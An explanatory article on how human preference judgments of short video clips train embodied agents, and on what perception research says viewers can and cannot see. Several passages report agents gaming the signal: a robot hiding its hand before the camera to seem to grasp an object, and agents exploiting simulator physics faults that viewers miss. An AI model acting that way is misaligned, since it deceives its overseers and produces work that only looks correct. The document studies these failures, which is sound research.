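# Limits of human visual judgment as a training signal for embodied agents

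## How judgments of short video clips become a reward

Reinforcement learning from human preferences trains an AI system toward a goal that nobody has managed to write as a formula. People watch pairs of short videos of the system's behavior and pick the better one. A neural network learns to predict their picks, and the system then learns to behave in ways the network scores highly. Most people now encounter the method through chatbots, where people compare written answers, but much of its early development used simulated robots and video games. With a robot, the person has to judge a moving body by eye.

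An *embodied agent* is an AI system that controls a physical or simulated body, such as a robot arm or a simulated walker. Its *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, by which it chooses its actions. Its *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions it goes through, and a *clip* shows one segment of that sequence. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function that gives a number for every step, and trial and error shifts the policy toward actions that collect more reward. Some behaviors, such as a backflip, are easy to recognize but hard to describe in code. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that researchers spent two hours writing a reward function for a backflip, and the simulated robot did flip, but far less elegantly than one they had trained by choosing between clips.

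OpenAI also acknowledged that the training works only as well as the viewer's sense of what correct behavior looks like. One robot, for example, learned to hold its hand between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to grasp the object. Psychologists have long studied what people can tell from moving pictures, mostly using dots, balls and animated figures. Almost none of those experiments involved an agent in training, so applying their results to one is an inference, which can be checked against the few direct observations from training.

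### The training loop

The method in its current form dates to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind. Earlier researchers had trained agents from comparisons, but on problems with about four degrees of freedom (independent ways to move), with rewards built from hand-coded features, or with simulated answers instead of human ones. Christiano and colleagues extended the method to deep neural networks, bodies with dozens of degrees of freedom, and viewers who knew nothing about the algorithm.

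The policy network is trained at the same time as a *reward model*, a network that predicts how good a viewer would find each moment of behavior.

1. The policy acts in the simulator and produces trajectories. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the total reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The software cuts pairs of clips, each 1 to 2 seconds long, out of those trajectories and plays them to a person. The person can answer that the left clip is better, that the right one is, that they tie, or "can't tell".
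3. The reward model adjusts to fit all the verdicts so far. Each verdict, including a tie, is a *preference label*. The software throws "can't tell" answers away.

Each label applies to a whole clip, but the reward model scores every step. Labelers don't mark the moment that decided their choice, so it can only be identified by fitting the model to many clips.

In these experiments, the person saw less than 1% of what the agent did. For the backflip, about 900 judgments, made in under an hour, guided some 70 hours of simulated experience. Because people judge so little of the agent's behavior, it matters which pairs of clips they see. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and showed people the pairs on which the three models' predictions differed most. They called this method crude, and on some tasks it did worse than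 picking pairs at random.

The reward model also needs new labels throughout training. When the researchers collected all the labels at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to endless rallies. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) explain in *Learning through human feedback* that the agent wanders into situations no one has judged, where the reward model may predict far too much reward. The tests with only early labels used computer-generated labels rather than human judgments, so a learned reward can fail even when every label is right.

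### From choices to numbers

To fit the reward model, one needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that works on the same principle as chess ratings. Add up the predicted rewards over each clip, and call the sums *a* for clip A and *b* for clip B. Then

> P(viewer prefers A) = exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*))

If the sums are 2.0 and 1.0, this gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 0.73. Sums of 102 and 101 would also give 0.73, because the result depends only on the difference between them. The rewards have no natural zero, and the researchers rescaled them before training the policy.

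But people make mistakes even when one clip is plainly better, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the viewer answers at random. The probability in the example becomes 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.71. The adjustment matters more when the sums are far apart. With a gap of 10, the plain formula gives the viewer about a 1 in 22,000 chance of picking the worse clip, so a single careless click would change the reward model a lot. The adjustment keeps that chance from falling below 5%, which limits the effect of one click.

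Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip. If about 73% of labels favor one sort of clip over another, the fitted model will score the favored sort roughly one point higher, regardless of why the viewers preferred it.

Summing reward over a clip assumes that a viewer totals up its good and bad moments. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, taught people the rules of a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid and had each of them compare 40 to 50 pairs of segments. Their choices fitted *regret*, meaning how far the moves fell short of the best moves available, better than they fitted the sum. Under regret, a driver who heads straight for the goal can beat one who has so far collected more points. In a follow-up, *Influencing Humans to Conform to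 Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) shifted people toward one way of judging or the other by displaying the relevant totals, by training them, and, less reliably, by rewording the question. A label therefore depends partly on how one asks. It is unclear how a stranger watching a walker for a second and a half would work out regret, because the stranger doesn't know the rules and the best move as players of a grid game do.

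### What the 2017 experiments found

Christiano and colleagues tested eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, and then taught three behaviors for which no reward function existed.

| Task | Labels | Who labeled |
|---|---|---|
| Six simulated robot tasks | 700 each | Contractors |
| Two more (Reacher and Cheetah) | 700 each | An author |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Contractors |
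| Backflip by a one-legged hopper | 900 | The authors |
| Two-legged "cheetah" running on one leg | 800 | The authors |
| Driving level with other cars in the game Enduro | About 1,300 | The authors |

The contractors took 3 to 5 seconds to judge the average pair of clips, and each task required between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. People who had designed the method labeled the clips for the backflip, its best-known result, so the evidence about untrained viewers comes from the contractors' tasks.

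The researchers compared human labels with perfect labels, which came from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher task reward. On the robot tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as perfect ones to equally efficient, except on Ant, a four-legged body, where they did clearly better. This was apparently because the contractors had been told to prefer an upright robot, which helped it learn to walk. On most Atari games, human labels did about as well as perfect ones or slightly worse, often matching a run with 40% fewer perfect labels. The researchers suggested that labeling mistakes, disagreement between contractors and an uneven pace of labeling may have caused the difference. In Qbert, a game of hopping between colored blocks, the agent never got past the first level on human labels, and the researchers suspected that short clips of the game confused people.

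These figures are weaker evidence than they appear, for two reasons. Each human result comes from a single run but is compared with an average of three or five runs with perfect labels. Those labels were also based on a reward from which the researchers had already removed the penalty for large torques, because viewers cannot see torque. The comparison therefore covers only behavior the contractors could see on the screen.

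The labelers also had detailed instructions. They were told to "select the one in which better things happen" and to judge only "events you actually witness in the clip", and each robot had its own rules. For Hopper, the joint nearest the pointed end should move to the right, and if the two clips were about equal, the one with the higher joint won. For Reacher, a green dot on the arm should stay close to a red dot. For Ant, staying upright mattered most, and speed to the right broke ties. Atari labelers had to play the game for five minutes beforehand. The robot labelers mostly compared the position, height and speed of a marked point, and nobody asked them whether a movement looked natural, safe or physically possible. Their success is decent evidence that people can follow a marked point for a second and a half, but much weaker evidence that they can make harder judgments.

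The researchers chose the length of the clips to get as much information as possible per minute of human labor. The reward model learned much less per comparison from single frames than from clips, and longer clips gave it more information per clip but less per frame. People needed a while just to understand what they were looking at in very short clips, but beyond a certain length, the time they needed grew linearly with the length of the clip. The researchers aimed for the shortest length at which this was true, which was 1.5 seconds for robots and 1.7 seconds for Atari. A length chosen this way is not necessarily one at which people see a body's movement accurately.

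Researchers still often label their own clips. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), citing Muslimani and Taylor, reports that fewer than half of the preference-learning algorithms proposed between 2012 and 2024 were tested with people other than their authors. In *CLARIFY* (2025), the researchers labeled the 1.5-second clips themselves. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers made 400 comparisons, but each clip's computed score was printed above it, so the study barely tested unaided visual judgment. Better evidence comes from *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where four people without a robotics background labeled four robot-arm tasks and the trained policies did about as well as with computed labels. On one dataset for a simulated walker, however, the score fell from 108 with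 computed labels to 91 with labels another team had gathered from people. In *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Muslimani and Taylor studied 16 people on two simple balancing tasks and found that a background in computer science made no significant difference to their method's advantage, though a study that small could miss a sizable difference.

### Human comparisons in robot learning in 2025 and 2026

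Nine years on, comparing videos is a minority technique in robotics. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, surveyed 114 reward models and described a move from rewards built task by task, some of them from human preferences, to reusable evaluators built on large pretrained networks, many of them vision-language models (VLMs), which take images or video together with text. Teams that refine policies on real robots mostly want other kinds of human help. *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists reinforcement learning on the robot's own attempts, targeted demonstrations, and takeovers in which a person takes the controls mid-task, but not comparisons. Researchers who still use comparisons tend to collect fewer of them and show the viewer more. Chen, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *CLIFT*, had a single expert compare 100 pairs of runs,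 each replayed from three camera views at once, and used the answers to choose among reward sequences that a VLM had proposed. After two rounds of training on the resulting reward, a humanoid's success rate at passing a plate from hand to hand rose from 53% to 96%. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, stopped asking only which run is better, a question with no clear answer when one robot serves toast with its gripper fingers and another uses the spatula but drops the toast. Their annotators watched whole runs and compared them on qualities they could name themselves, such as speed or carefulness, and the trained policies beat the next-best method by an average of 38 percentage points on four real-robot tasks. Researchers still use the older format on simulated benchmarks. For *PAWS* (2026), ten outside labelers made 500 side-by-side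 comparisons on each of two tasks, with no option to call a tie.

### Random error, systematic error and how to measure them

A *random error* is a labeling mistake that favors neither behavior, such as a slip of the finger, a lapse of attention, or a guess between clips that look alike. These mistakes average out over many labels. A *systematic error* is one that most viewers make in the same direction, so collecting more labels does not remove it. If each viewer independently has a 70% chance of picking the better of two clips, the majority of 11 viewers is right about 92% of the time, and adding viewers pushes that toward 100%. If an illusion cuts each viewer's chance to 30%, the majority is right about 8% of the time, and adding viewers pushes that toward zero. The 10% allowance in Christiano and colleagues' formula accounts for random error but not for the systematic error an illusion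 causes.

Random error also hurts training, since labels are always limited. In *Residual Reward Models*, simulated labelers judged a robot arm pressing a button. With 10% of labels wrong, an existing method reached 16% success in the allotted training, and with 15% wrong it reached 2%. Training on the true reward reached 100%. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) cites a much smaller loss of 20% for a different method at the same 10% error rate, so the damage evidently depends a lot on the algorithm. The same paper lists reasons why non-experts mislabel, including that it is hard to choose between two equally undesirable motions.

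Researchers usually check labels by measuring how often viewers agree. In *R2S-Eval* (2026), three annotators compared 200 pairs of robot videos in each of two settings, and all three agreed on 78.5% of pairs in one setting and 80% in the other. Those figures would result if each annotator independently departed from a common answer 7 or 8% of the time, which is not far from the rate Christiano and colleagues had assumed. But annotators also agree when the same misleading video fools all of them. Detecting such systematic errors requires a record that doesn't depend on human vision, such as the simulator's log of forces and positions.

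Perception researchers know which clips contain errors because they add the errors themselves. They alter some clips by a known amount, leave others intact, and ask viewers which ones look wrong. A *hit* is a report of an error in an altered clip, and a *false alarm* is a report of an error in an intact one. Both rates are needed to judge a viewer's accuracy, because someone who objects to every clip scores 100% hits. For example, a cautious viewer might object to 80% of the altered clips and 30% of the intact ones, while a suspicious viewer objects to 95% and 61%. The usual measure of sensitivity, *d′*, converts both rates to positions on a normal curve and subtracts the false-alarm position from the hit position. It is about 1.4 for both viewers, which means they distinguish altered clips from intact ones equally well and the suspicious viewer is just more willing to report an error.

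A *detection threshold* is the size an error must reach before viewers notice it at a set rate. When viewers must say which of two clips contains the error, guessing is right 50% of the time, so experimenters often set the rate at 75%, halfway between guessing and a perfect score. A threshold applies to one kind of error in one kind of display, and it can change with a different camera angle or a plainer figure.

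By inference, labels used for training will barely reflect flaws smaller than the threshold. If two clips differed only by such a flaw, viewers would choose almost at random and the reward model would learn almost nothing about it. But clips from a learning agent nearly always differ in other ways too. If the flawed gait also carries the hopper a little farther to the right, viewers who follow the contractors' rule will repeatedly pick that clip.

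## What viewers can tell from the movement of a body

Whether viewers notice a flaw in a gait depends on how much they can see in a moving body, and they see a lot when the body is human. In 1973 the Swedish psychologist Gunnar Johansson attached small lights to an actor's joints and filmed the actor so that only the lights showed. In *Perception of Human Motion*, a review of the research that followed, Blake and Shiffrar (2007) note that a single frame usually looks like a meaningless group of dots. When the film runs, people who have never seen one before recognize a person walking, running or dancing, and 10 to 12 dots are enough. Psychologists call these films *point-light displays* and the movement of living bodies *biological motion*.

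### How much a few dots reveal

Viewers can recognize a moving person in a fraction of a second. Johansson (1976), in *Spatio-temporal differentiation and integration in visual motion perception*, showed viewers ten moving spots for between 0.1 and 0.5 seconds. At 0.2 seconds every viewer saw a person in motion, and at 0.1 seconds 40% did.

Viewers need more time to make finer judgments. *Perception of Human Motion with Different Geometric Models* (Hodgins, O'Brien and Tumblin, 1998) cites a 1978 experiment in which viewers needed 1.6 to 2.7 seconds, or about two step cycles, to tell whether a walker was a man or a woman. The robot clips that Christiano and colleagues used for training lasted 1.5 seconds. This suggests that the clips were long enough to show that a humanoid is walking, but may be a little short for judging how it walks, unless it steps faster than a person.

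Blake and Shiffrar report that viewers can also use the dots on a moving body to identify a walker, recognize the emotion behind an action (sometimes from the movement of one limb) and tell how springy the ground is. Viewers can still find the walker when the experimenter adds moving dots that far outnumber the ones on the body.

Some changes do spoil the impression, though. Viewers have serious trouble when the dots of a point-light figure move out of time with one another. When the figure walks abnormally slowly, they see something rotating in depth instead of a slow walk. They are also less sensitive to a figure at the edge of their vision, and enlarging it doesn't make up for that. This could matter when labelers compare clips side by side, since a person looking at one clip sees the other in peripheral vision. That is an inference, because the experiments did not involve labeling clips.

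### Judging the weight of a lifted box

Viewers can also judge how heavy an object is by watching someone lift it, although a camera doesn't record weight. Runeson and Frykholm (1981), in *Visual perception of lifted weight*, filmed an actor lifting and carrying a box so that only 21 bright patches on the actor and the box were visible, and asked 26 viewers how heavy the box was. For each kilogram added to the box, the estimates rose by 0.87 kilograms on average, with a standard deviation of 3.8 kilograms. In a second experiment, people judged the weight of boxes both by watching live lifts and by lifting the boxes themselves. When they watched, their estimates rose by 1.00 kilogram per kilogram, with a standard deviation of 3.1 kilograms. When they lifted, their estimates exaggerated the differences between boxes, rising by 1.20 kilograms per kilogram, but were more consistent, with a standard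 deviation of 2.0 kilograms.

The viewers didn't seem to know how they judged the weight. *Visual perception of lifted weight* (2025), a blog post named after the paper, describes pilot studies in which the lifters were fully visible. Most viewers said they relied on the lifter's face, visible muscle strain and sounds, and only some mentioned how the body moved. The dot displays removed the face, muscles and sound, but the estimates were still good. Labelers may be equally unaware of what decides their choices, though this is an inference. If they are, asking them why they preferred a clip won't reliably reveal the cue.

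Bingham (1987), in *Kinematic Form and Scaling*, points out that the experimenters helped the viewers by showing them a medium lift and telling them its weight before each block of five judgments. This gave the viewers one point on the scale but not the distances between the other weights, so Bingham argues that they must have taken those distances from the movement.

In 1983 the same two researchers tested whether viewers could see what a lifter expected or pretended. *Using kinematics to perceive expectations and deception* (2025), another blog post, summarizes the experiments. In one, viewers judged the weight of a box from film that stopped just before the lift. The lifters knew the weight in advance, and people brace themselves differently for a heavy box than for a light one. Three viewers got every weight right, and two others made one error each.

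In the other experiment, actors lifted a 4-kilogram box while pretending that it weighed 6.5, 11.5 or 19 kilograms, and viewers saw these lifts mixed with honest lifts of boxes of those three weights. Viewers spotted the pretense more often when the pretended weight was heavier. Their estimates of the pretended weight also rose with it, while their estimates of the real weight stayed roughly level but were too high.

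The two researchers explained these results with a principle they called the *kinematic specification of dynamics*. Kinematics describes only a body's position, speed and acceleration. Dynamics adds the causes of its motion, which for them included mass, force, and a person's expectations and intentions. According to the principle, mechanics constrains a moving body so tightly that different causes produce different patterns of movement, and a viewer who is sensitive to the pattern can see the cause.

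Balance is their main example. A 60-kilogram person who holds a 15-kilogram box 40 centimeters in front of the middle of their feet has to shift their weight back by 15 × 40 / 60, or 10 centimeters, to stay balanced over that point. With a 4-kilogram box, the shift is less than 3 centimeters. Someone pretending that the light box is heavy can easily lift it slowly, but leaning back as far as the heavy box requires would put them off balance. Speed is therefore a poor guide to the true weight, but Bingham notes that the two researchers acknowledged that slow lifts make a box look heavy.

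### Whether viewers see forces or use shortcuts

Other psychologists think viewers rely on a *heuristic*, a simple rule that uses one or two visible cues and works until circumstances change. For example, Hodgins and colleagues recount that viewers could tell a walker's sex from just two dots on the ankles, and that the experimenters later attributed this to stride length.

Shim, Hecht and colleagues (2009), in *The limits of visual mass perception*, first reproduced the finding that viewers can judge the mass of a lifted box well. Viewers handled a box of known mass, then watched one person lift boxes of 2.3 to 29.5 kilograms. Their estimates were off by 4 kilograms on average and had a correlation of 0.9 with the true masses. When the researchers erased the lifter and left only the dots on the box, the correlation fell to 0.52. The box's movement therefore gives viewers some information,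 but most of their accuracy comes from seeing the lifter's body.

Viewers watched lifts played at 80% to 120% of normal speed. The faster the playback, the lighter the box looked. A few viewers suspected a trick, but most didn't notice anything wrong with the speed. Seeing the lifter weakened the effect for a 22.7-kilogram box but not for a 9.1-kilogram one.

In the last experiment, one group watched a 58-kilogram gymnast and another watched a 141-kilogram strong man. Viewers guessed from the dots that the gymnast weighed 83 kilograms and the strong man 75. The two groups gave similar estimates for the weight of the boxes, though the gymnast's was 29.5 kilograms and the strong man's was 75. Each box weighed a little over half as much as the person lifting it. The balance calculation above depends on the same ratio, so a heavier lifter needs to lean less for a given box. Shim and colleagues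 concluded that viewers were responding to the lifter's effort rather than the mass of the box.

Viewers may also rely on a cue that isn't the best one available. Hamilton, Joyce and colleagues (2005), in *Kinematic cues in perceptual weight judgement and their origins in box lifting*, recorded ten people who lifted small boxes with one hand without knowing how heavy they were. The best predictor of weight was the duration of the grasp, the near-standstill while the fingers take hold of the box. On its own it accounted for 34% of the variation in weight, against 19% for the duration of the lift. The researchers then changed the timing in videos of a hand lifting boxes. Viewers relied mostly on how long the lift took. The grasp affected their estimates less, even when the researchers varied it from a tenth to five times its normal duration.

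Valenti and Costall (1997), in *Visual Perception of Lifted Weight From Kinematic and Static (Photographic) Displays*, found that people could distinguish lifted weights impressively well even from still photographs of certain moments in the lift. This result is compatible with either theory, because a photograph shows how far a person is leaning.

Shim and colleagues doubt that any experiment could settle the dispute. For training, it matters more that viewers rank weights well when the lifter, the speed and the view stay the same, and err in a predictable direction when one of these changes without their knowledge. Viewers don't know how strong a robot arm's motors are, and a clip's playback speed can be changed in software. This suggests that a crate will look light if a robot lifts it quickly and smoothly, and that clips that run slightly too fast will make the robot's work look easier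 than it is.

### Upside-down and scrambled walkers

People see human movement much less well when it is upside down. Inverted point-light figures are hard to recognize, and Blake and Shiffrar report that warning viewers to expect upside-down people doesn't help. Viewers can learn to detect these figures with practice, but they do it by looking for conspicuous clusters of dots and don't see a whole person.

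*The Inversion Effect in Biological Motion Perception* (Troje and Westhoff, 2006) found evidence against the idea that viewers do worse with upside-down walkers because people become experts in the arrangement of an upright body, as they do with faces. Troje and Westhoff scrambled point-light walkers so that each dot kept its own motion but started from a random place, which removed the arrangement of the body. Viewers could still tell which way the walker was facing, for both people and animals, and they still did worse when the scrambled dots were upside down. The researchers then inverted only parts of the display and found that the information about direction came entirely from the motion of the feet. According to *Understanding biological motion through the lens of animate motion processing*, a 2025 review, inverting the feet alone disrupts judgments of direction much more than inverting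 everything except the feet.

Troje and Westhoff suggest that human vision detects animals in general with a filter tuned to how their limbs move as they travel over the ground. In later experiments by Chang and Troje, scrambled dot displays of humans, cats and pigeons gave viewers an impression of life within 0.2 seconds, but this also depended on the dots being shown the right way up.

*The Effect of Object and Event Orientation on Perception of Biological Motion* separates the body's orientation from the event's by using a point-light figure that walked on its hands. Viewers detected the figure better when the display was upright, with the hands on the ground and the legs in the air. Flipping the display put the head back on top but also put the ground above the walker, and viewers detected the figure less well. A familiar relation between the moving limbs and the ground evidently helped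 viewers more than a familiar posture did.

The cue from the feet is not always available. In *The role of spatial and temporal information in biological motion perception*, viewers couldn't tell which way a scrambled walker was facing. The psychologist James Cutting had built this walker from a mathematical formula, and its limbs moved more symmetrically than a real person's, so the feet revealed less about its direction. Hodgins and colleagues report that people still readily recognize Cutting's synthetic walkers as human when the dots are in their proper places. Synthetic motion can therefore pass for human even when it lacks a detail that viewers can use.

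If the same holds for agents, viewers should pay more attention to how a simulated walker's feet meet the ground than to how its trunk or arms move. A walker with lifelike steps could then get good labels despite wasteful movement in its upper body. This prediction goes well beyond the experiments, in which viewers judged direction and signs of life, not quality. It also assumes that viewers still rely mostly on the feet when they can see the whole body.

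### From human bodies to machines

Many of the bodies in preference training, such as the one-legged hopper and the four-legged Ant, look nothing like a person. Some evidence suggests that people's skill extends to other bodies. Blake and Shiffrar cite experiments in which viewers identified a camel, a goat, a baboon, a horse and an elephant from moving dots, and others in which viewers judged a dog's size from its stride rate. But people have seen these animals before, at least in pictures, and recognizing an elephant is easier than telling whether it is walking well.

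The skill may not extend far beyond familiar bodies. Hodgins and colleagues describe an experiment with a much simpler display of two dots, one fixed and the other swinging 15 degrees to either side like the end of a pendulum. Viewers saw a flexible bar bending instead of a rigid bar swinging. Yet they see rigid limbs when a dozen dots swing in much the same way on a walking person. The researchers suggest that the number of dots may explain the difference, or that walking is so familiar that it overrides the impression of bending.

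Their own experiments come closer to the clips that labelers see. They used a human runner from a physics simulation, in which control routines computed the torques at the joints, and changed its upper-body motion in three ways. Some viewers saw runners whose torso twisted more with each stride, others a larger arm swing, and others irregular wobbling at the waist, shoulders and neck. Viewers watched pairs of 4-second clips and said whether the two motions were the same or different. Each viewer judged 20 pairs with a stick figure and 20 with a solid figure with a recognizable human shape.

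To score the answers, the researchers used a relative of *d′*:

> log(α) = ½ × [ln(*H* / (1 − *H*)) − ln(*F* / (1 − *F*))]

*H* is the hit rate and *F* is the false-alarm rate, both counting answers of "different". Someone who guesses scores 0. A score of 1.0 corresponds to 73% correct for a viewer who doesn't favor either answer. The last column below uses that relation to show what the average gain would mean for a viewer who was right 73% of the time with the stick figure.

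| Change to the runner | Largest change | Viewers | Average gain with the solid figure | 73% correct would become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torso twist | 10 times the original | 26 | 0.43 | 81% |
| Arm swing | 1.5 times the original | 24 | 0.41 | 80% |
| Added wobble | About 9 degrees either way | 26 | 0.74 | 85% |

Viewers did better with the solid figure than with the stick figure in all three experiments, and the difference was statistically significant each time. Several viewers who did worse with the stick figure were certain they had done better with it. The choice of figure can therefore change what people see even when the movement is identical. This suggests that a team that draws its agent as a few plain rods may get labels that miss differences people would have noticed on a fuller body.

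It is less clear that the human shape was responsible. The solid figure was more humanlike than the stick figure, but it was also more detailed, and each of its parts gave viewers more to track. Hodgins and colleagues tested only running and warn that stick figures might work better for some other kinds of change. They add that a complex but abstract figure, such as a crash-test dummy with markings at the center of mass of each body part, could make particular features of a motion easier to see.

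Experience with a particular motion may matter as much as the figure does. When the three researchers took their own tests, they answered nearly every question correctly with both figures. In preference learning, researchers often label their own clips. Someone who has watched the same walker for weeks may see differences on a crude figure that a stranger would miss, and their labels would then overstate how well the method would work with the public. The evidence for this is slim, though, because it comes from three people who knew the stimuli very well, and the three researchers called for a larger test.

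Informal observation also suggested that the camera's movement affected how the runner looked. The runner seemed more natural when the camera followed at a constant speed. When the camera matched the runner's slight speeding up and slowing down within each stride, the same motion looked jerky. If this holds for other bodies, a viewer could mark down a gait because of how the software films it.

### Which gaits viewers are likely to reward

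We can infer two predictions about training from these experiments. Viewers should be best at telling good gaits from bad ones when the body is humanlike. When the instructions leave room for taste, viewers should tend to reward movement that looks familiar, even if a different gait would suit the machine better.

The first prediction is based on how much people can read from human movement in a short time, and on the solid runner. The second also requires that viewers like certain kinds of movement, not just that they are sensitive to them, and none of these experiments asked viewers which of two gaits was better. But a labeler who can't tell how strong a machine's motors are or where its weight lies can do little except compare it with people and animals. In the lifting experiments, where that comparison was wrong, viewers read effort from the movement and misjudged both the box and the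 lifter.

Suppose a two-legged robot with heavy legs and a light trunk saves energy by shuffling in a deep crouch. It covers the same distance in a clip as a version that strides upright, but 65% of viewers prefer the stride. Under the basic Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model will score the striding clip higher by ln(0.65 / 0.35), or about 0.62 points. The score doesn't reflect the energy saved by crouching, because viewers can't see energy use or torque. The policy would then learn to stride and use more power, and more labels would not correct the error because it is systematic.

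The effect should be much weaker where labelers follow a specific rule. Contractors told to pick the hopper whose marked joint travels farther right have little reason to care whether it moves like an animal, except perhaps when two clips are nearly tied. Familiar movement may also be a good choice for some machines. A humanoid with roughly human proportions faces some of the same balance problems as a person, so a preference for humanlike walking could steer it toward a sensible gait.

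Researchers could test both predictions with gaits produced without human labels and a simulator's record of energy use, falls and joint forces. To test the first, they would add flaws of known size to the gaits of a humanoid and several unfamiliar machines, all drawn in equal detail, and measure how well viewers detect the flaws. If viewers did equally well on all the bodies, or did so after a few minutes of practice with the unfamiliar ones, the human shape would matter little. To test the second, they would pair gaits that match in speed and stability, with the stranger-looking one using less energy, and ask viewers which they prefer. This prediction would fail if viewers had no overall preference for the familiar gait, or if their preference disappeared after they had watched the machine for a while.

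## Which violations of physics viewers notice

Some strange gaits are physically possible, but a simulated agent can also move in ways that no real body could, because simulators only approximate physics. They advance time in small steps and often replace complicated shapes with simpler ones, such as spheres, to detect contact faster. As a result, objects can bounce apart before they meet or leave a collision at the wrong speed. If one of these faults helps an agent earn reward, the agent may discover it through trial and error. In preference training, the agent keeps the benefit unless a viewer notices something wrong.

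Most of the evidence on what viewers notice comes from computer graphics. Animators and game developers violate physics on purpose, for example to save computing time or to make a ball land in a chosen spot, and they want to know how large the violations can be before viewers notice.

### Errors in mid-air

Jumps are a good test because the physics is simple. If we ignore air resistance, a jumper's center of mass keeps the same horizontal velocity from takeoff to landing, and gravity changes its vertical velocity by 9.8 meters per second every second. Neither a robot nor a person can alter this motion in midair, because there is nothing to push against.

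Reitsma and Pollard (2003), in *Perceptual Metrics for Character Animation*, added errors to animated human jumps and measured how well people detected them. People noticed errors in horizontal velocity more easily than errors in vertical velocity, and added acceleration more easily than added deceleration. One possible reason for the first result is that horizontal velocity should stay constant during a jump, while vertical velocity changes the whole time, so a viewer has to notice that it is changing by the wrong amount.

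In a follow-up, *Effect of Character Animacy and Preparatory Motion on Perceptual Magnitude of Errors*, Reitsma, Andrews and Pollard (2008) applied the same set of airborne motions to three types of character. The size and type of error had similar effects across characters, but viewers were more sensitive to some errors on the more humanlike ones. Seeing the character prepare for the jump seemed to help viewers notice errors, but the researchers found no evidence that viewers were spotting a mismatch between the preparation and the jump.

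*Perceptual Evaluation of Motion Editing for Realistic Throwing Animations* (Vicovaro, Hoyet and colleagues, 2014) adds some details of the 2008 results. Viewers accepted gravity that was too strong more readily than gravity that was too weak, and they were more sensitive to changes in gravity when watching a jumping human figure than when watching a flying ball. This suggests that labelers will catch an impossible jump more often on a humanoid than on a one-legged hopper.

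Viewers may be especially bad at judging spin. A body in the air can't change its angular momentum, the total amount of rotation it carries, although it can turn faster by tucking in its limbs. Vicovaro and colleagues cite a 2007 experiment in which viewers were insensitive even to substantial changes in angular momentum during a flight. This suggests that viewers could mistake a simulated robot that gains angular momentum in mid-air for one that is very good at backflips.

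### Errors in collisions

*Evaluating the visual fidelity of physically based animations* (O'Sullivan, Dingliana and colleagues, 2003) measured how much error people accept when one ball hits another. A moving ball struck a stationary one at an angle, and the viewer said whether the collision looked natural or distorted. The researchers told viewers to imagine that the balls had the same mass and were in outer space, without gravity or friction. They ran three blocks of experiments with 14 or 15 people in each.

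A *staircase* procedure measures each viewer's limit. The program starts with a correct collision and increases the error until the viewer calls it distorted, then reduces the error until the viewer accepts the collision again, and repeats this until the direction has changed eight times. Another staircase starts from a glaring error and works down. The program mixes trials from several staircases so that the viewer can't guess what comes next. The average error at the last four turning points is the viewer's *acceptance threshold*, the size of error that they call natural half the time. Since viewers judge one event at a time, this threshold depends on how willing they are to object as well as on what they can see.

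Viewers accepted some errors much more readily than others:

- **Speed:** They accepted balls that left the collision too fast more readily than balls that left too slowly.
- **Angle:** They accepted paths that spread too far apart more readily than paths that stayed too close together.
- **Which ball:** They accepted far larger errors in the path of the striking ball than in the path of the ball it hit. The researchers assumed that viewers were watching the ball that was hit.
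- **Timing:** On average, they accepted a pause of 60 milliseconds between the impact and the response.
- **Gaps:** They accepted balls that bounced apart without touching, and they accepted much larger gaps when the camera angle hid the space between the balls.

Viewers were also more tolerant of errors in spin than of errors in speed, and again they preferred too much to too little. In the spin experiment, the moving ball hit a block or a more complicated object, and viewers complained that the task was hard. O'Sullivan and colleagues point out that the wrong spin would have been right if the object had been made of a denser or lighter material, and viewers had to remember that it wasn't. An error can therefore look correct when viewers don't know an object's mass, and people judge mass coarsely. In Hoyet, Multon and colleagues (2010), *Can We Distinguish Biological Motions of Virtual Humans?*,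 for example, viewers could distinguish a 6-kilogram lift from another lift only when the weights differed by about half.

To estimate how viewers would respond to errors of other sizes, O'Sullivan and colleagues used a bell curve, which simplifies to

> P(viewer accepts the error) = 2^(−(*x* / *T*)²)

Here *x* is the size of the error and *T* is the acceptance threshold. An error half the threshold passes 84% of the time, and an error twice the threshold passes 6% of the time. For pauses, those errors would be 30 and 120 milliseconds. The researchers fitted a separate curve to each direction of error, because the thresholds differ, and warned that the curves apply only to simple events like the ones they tested.

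The display also affects which errors viewers accept. In *Observers' sensitivity to dynamic anomalies in collisions* (1987), Kaiser and Proffitt used small flat disks and concluded that viewers were competent at telling correct collisions from impossible ones, with or without friction. Their viewers also refused to accept any gap. O'Sullivan and colleagues followed this work but used larger, three-dimensional balls, and their viewers accepted angle errors almost twice as large.

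A busy scene probably makes errors harder to see. O'Sullivan and colleagues report from earlier work that people miss more faulty collisions when they are looking elsewhere or when many similar objects are moving. Hoyet and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Reitsma and O'Sullivan in which viewers were significantly more tolerant of certain errors in realistic scenarios. If busy scenes do hide errors, thresholds measured with two balls on a plain grid are too strict for a robot in a cluttered kitchen, though none of these studies tested that.

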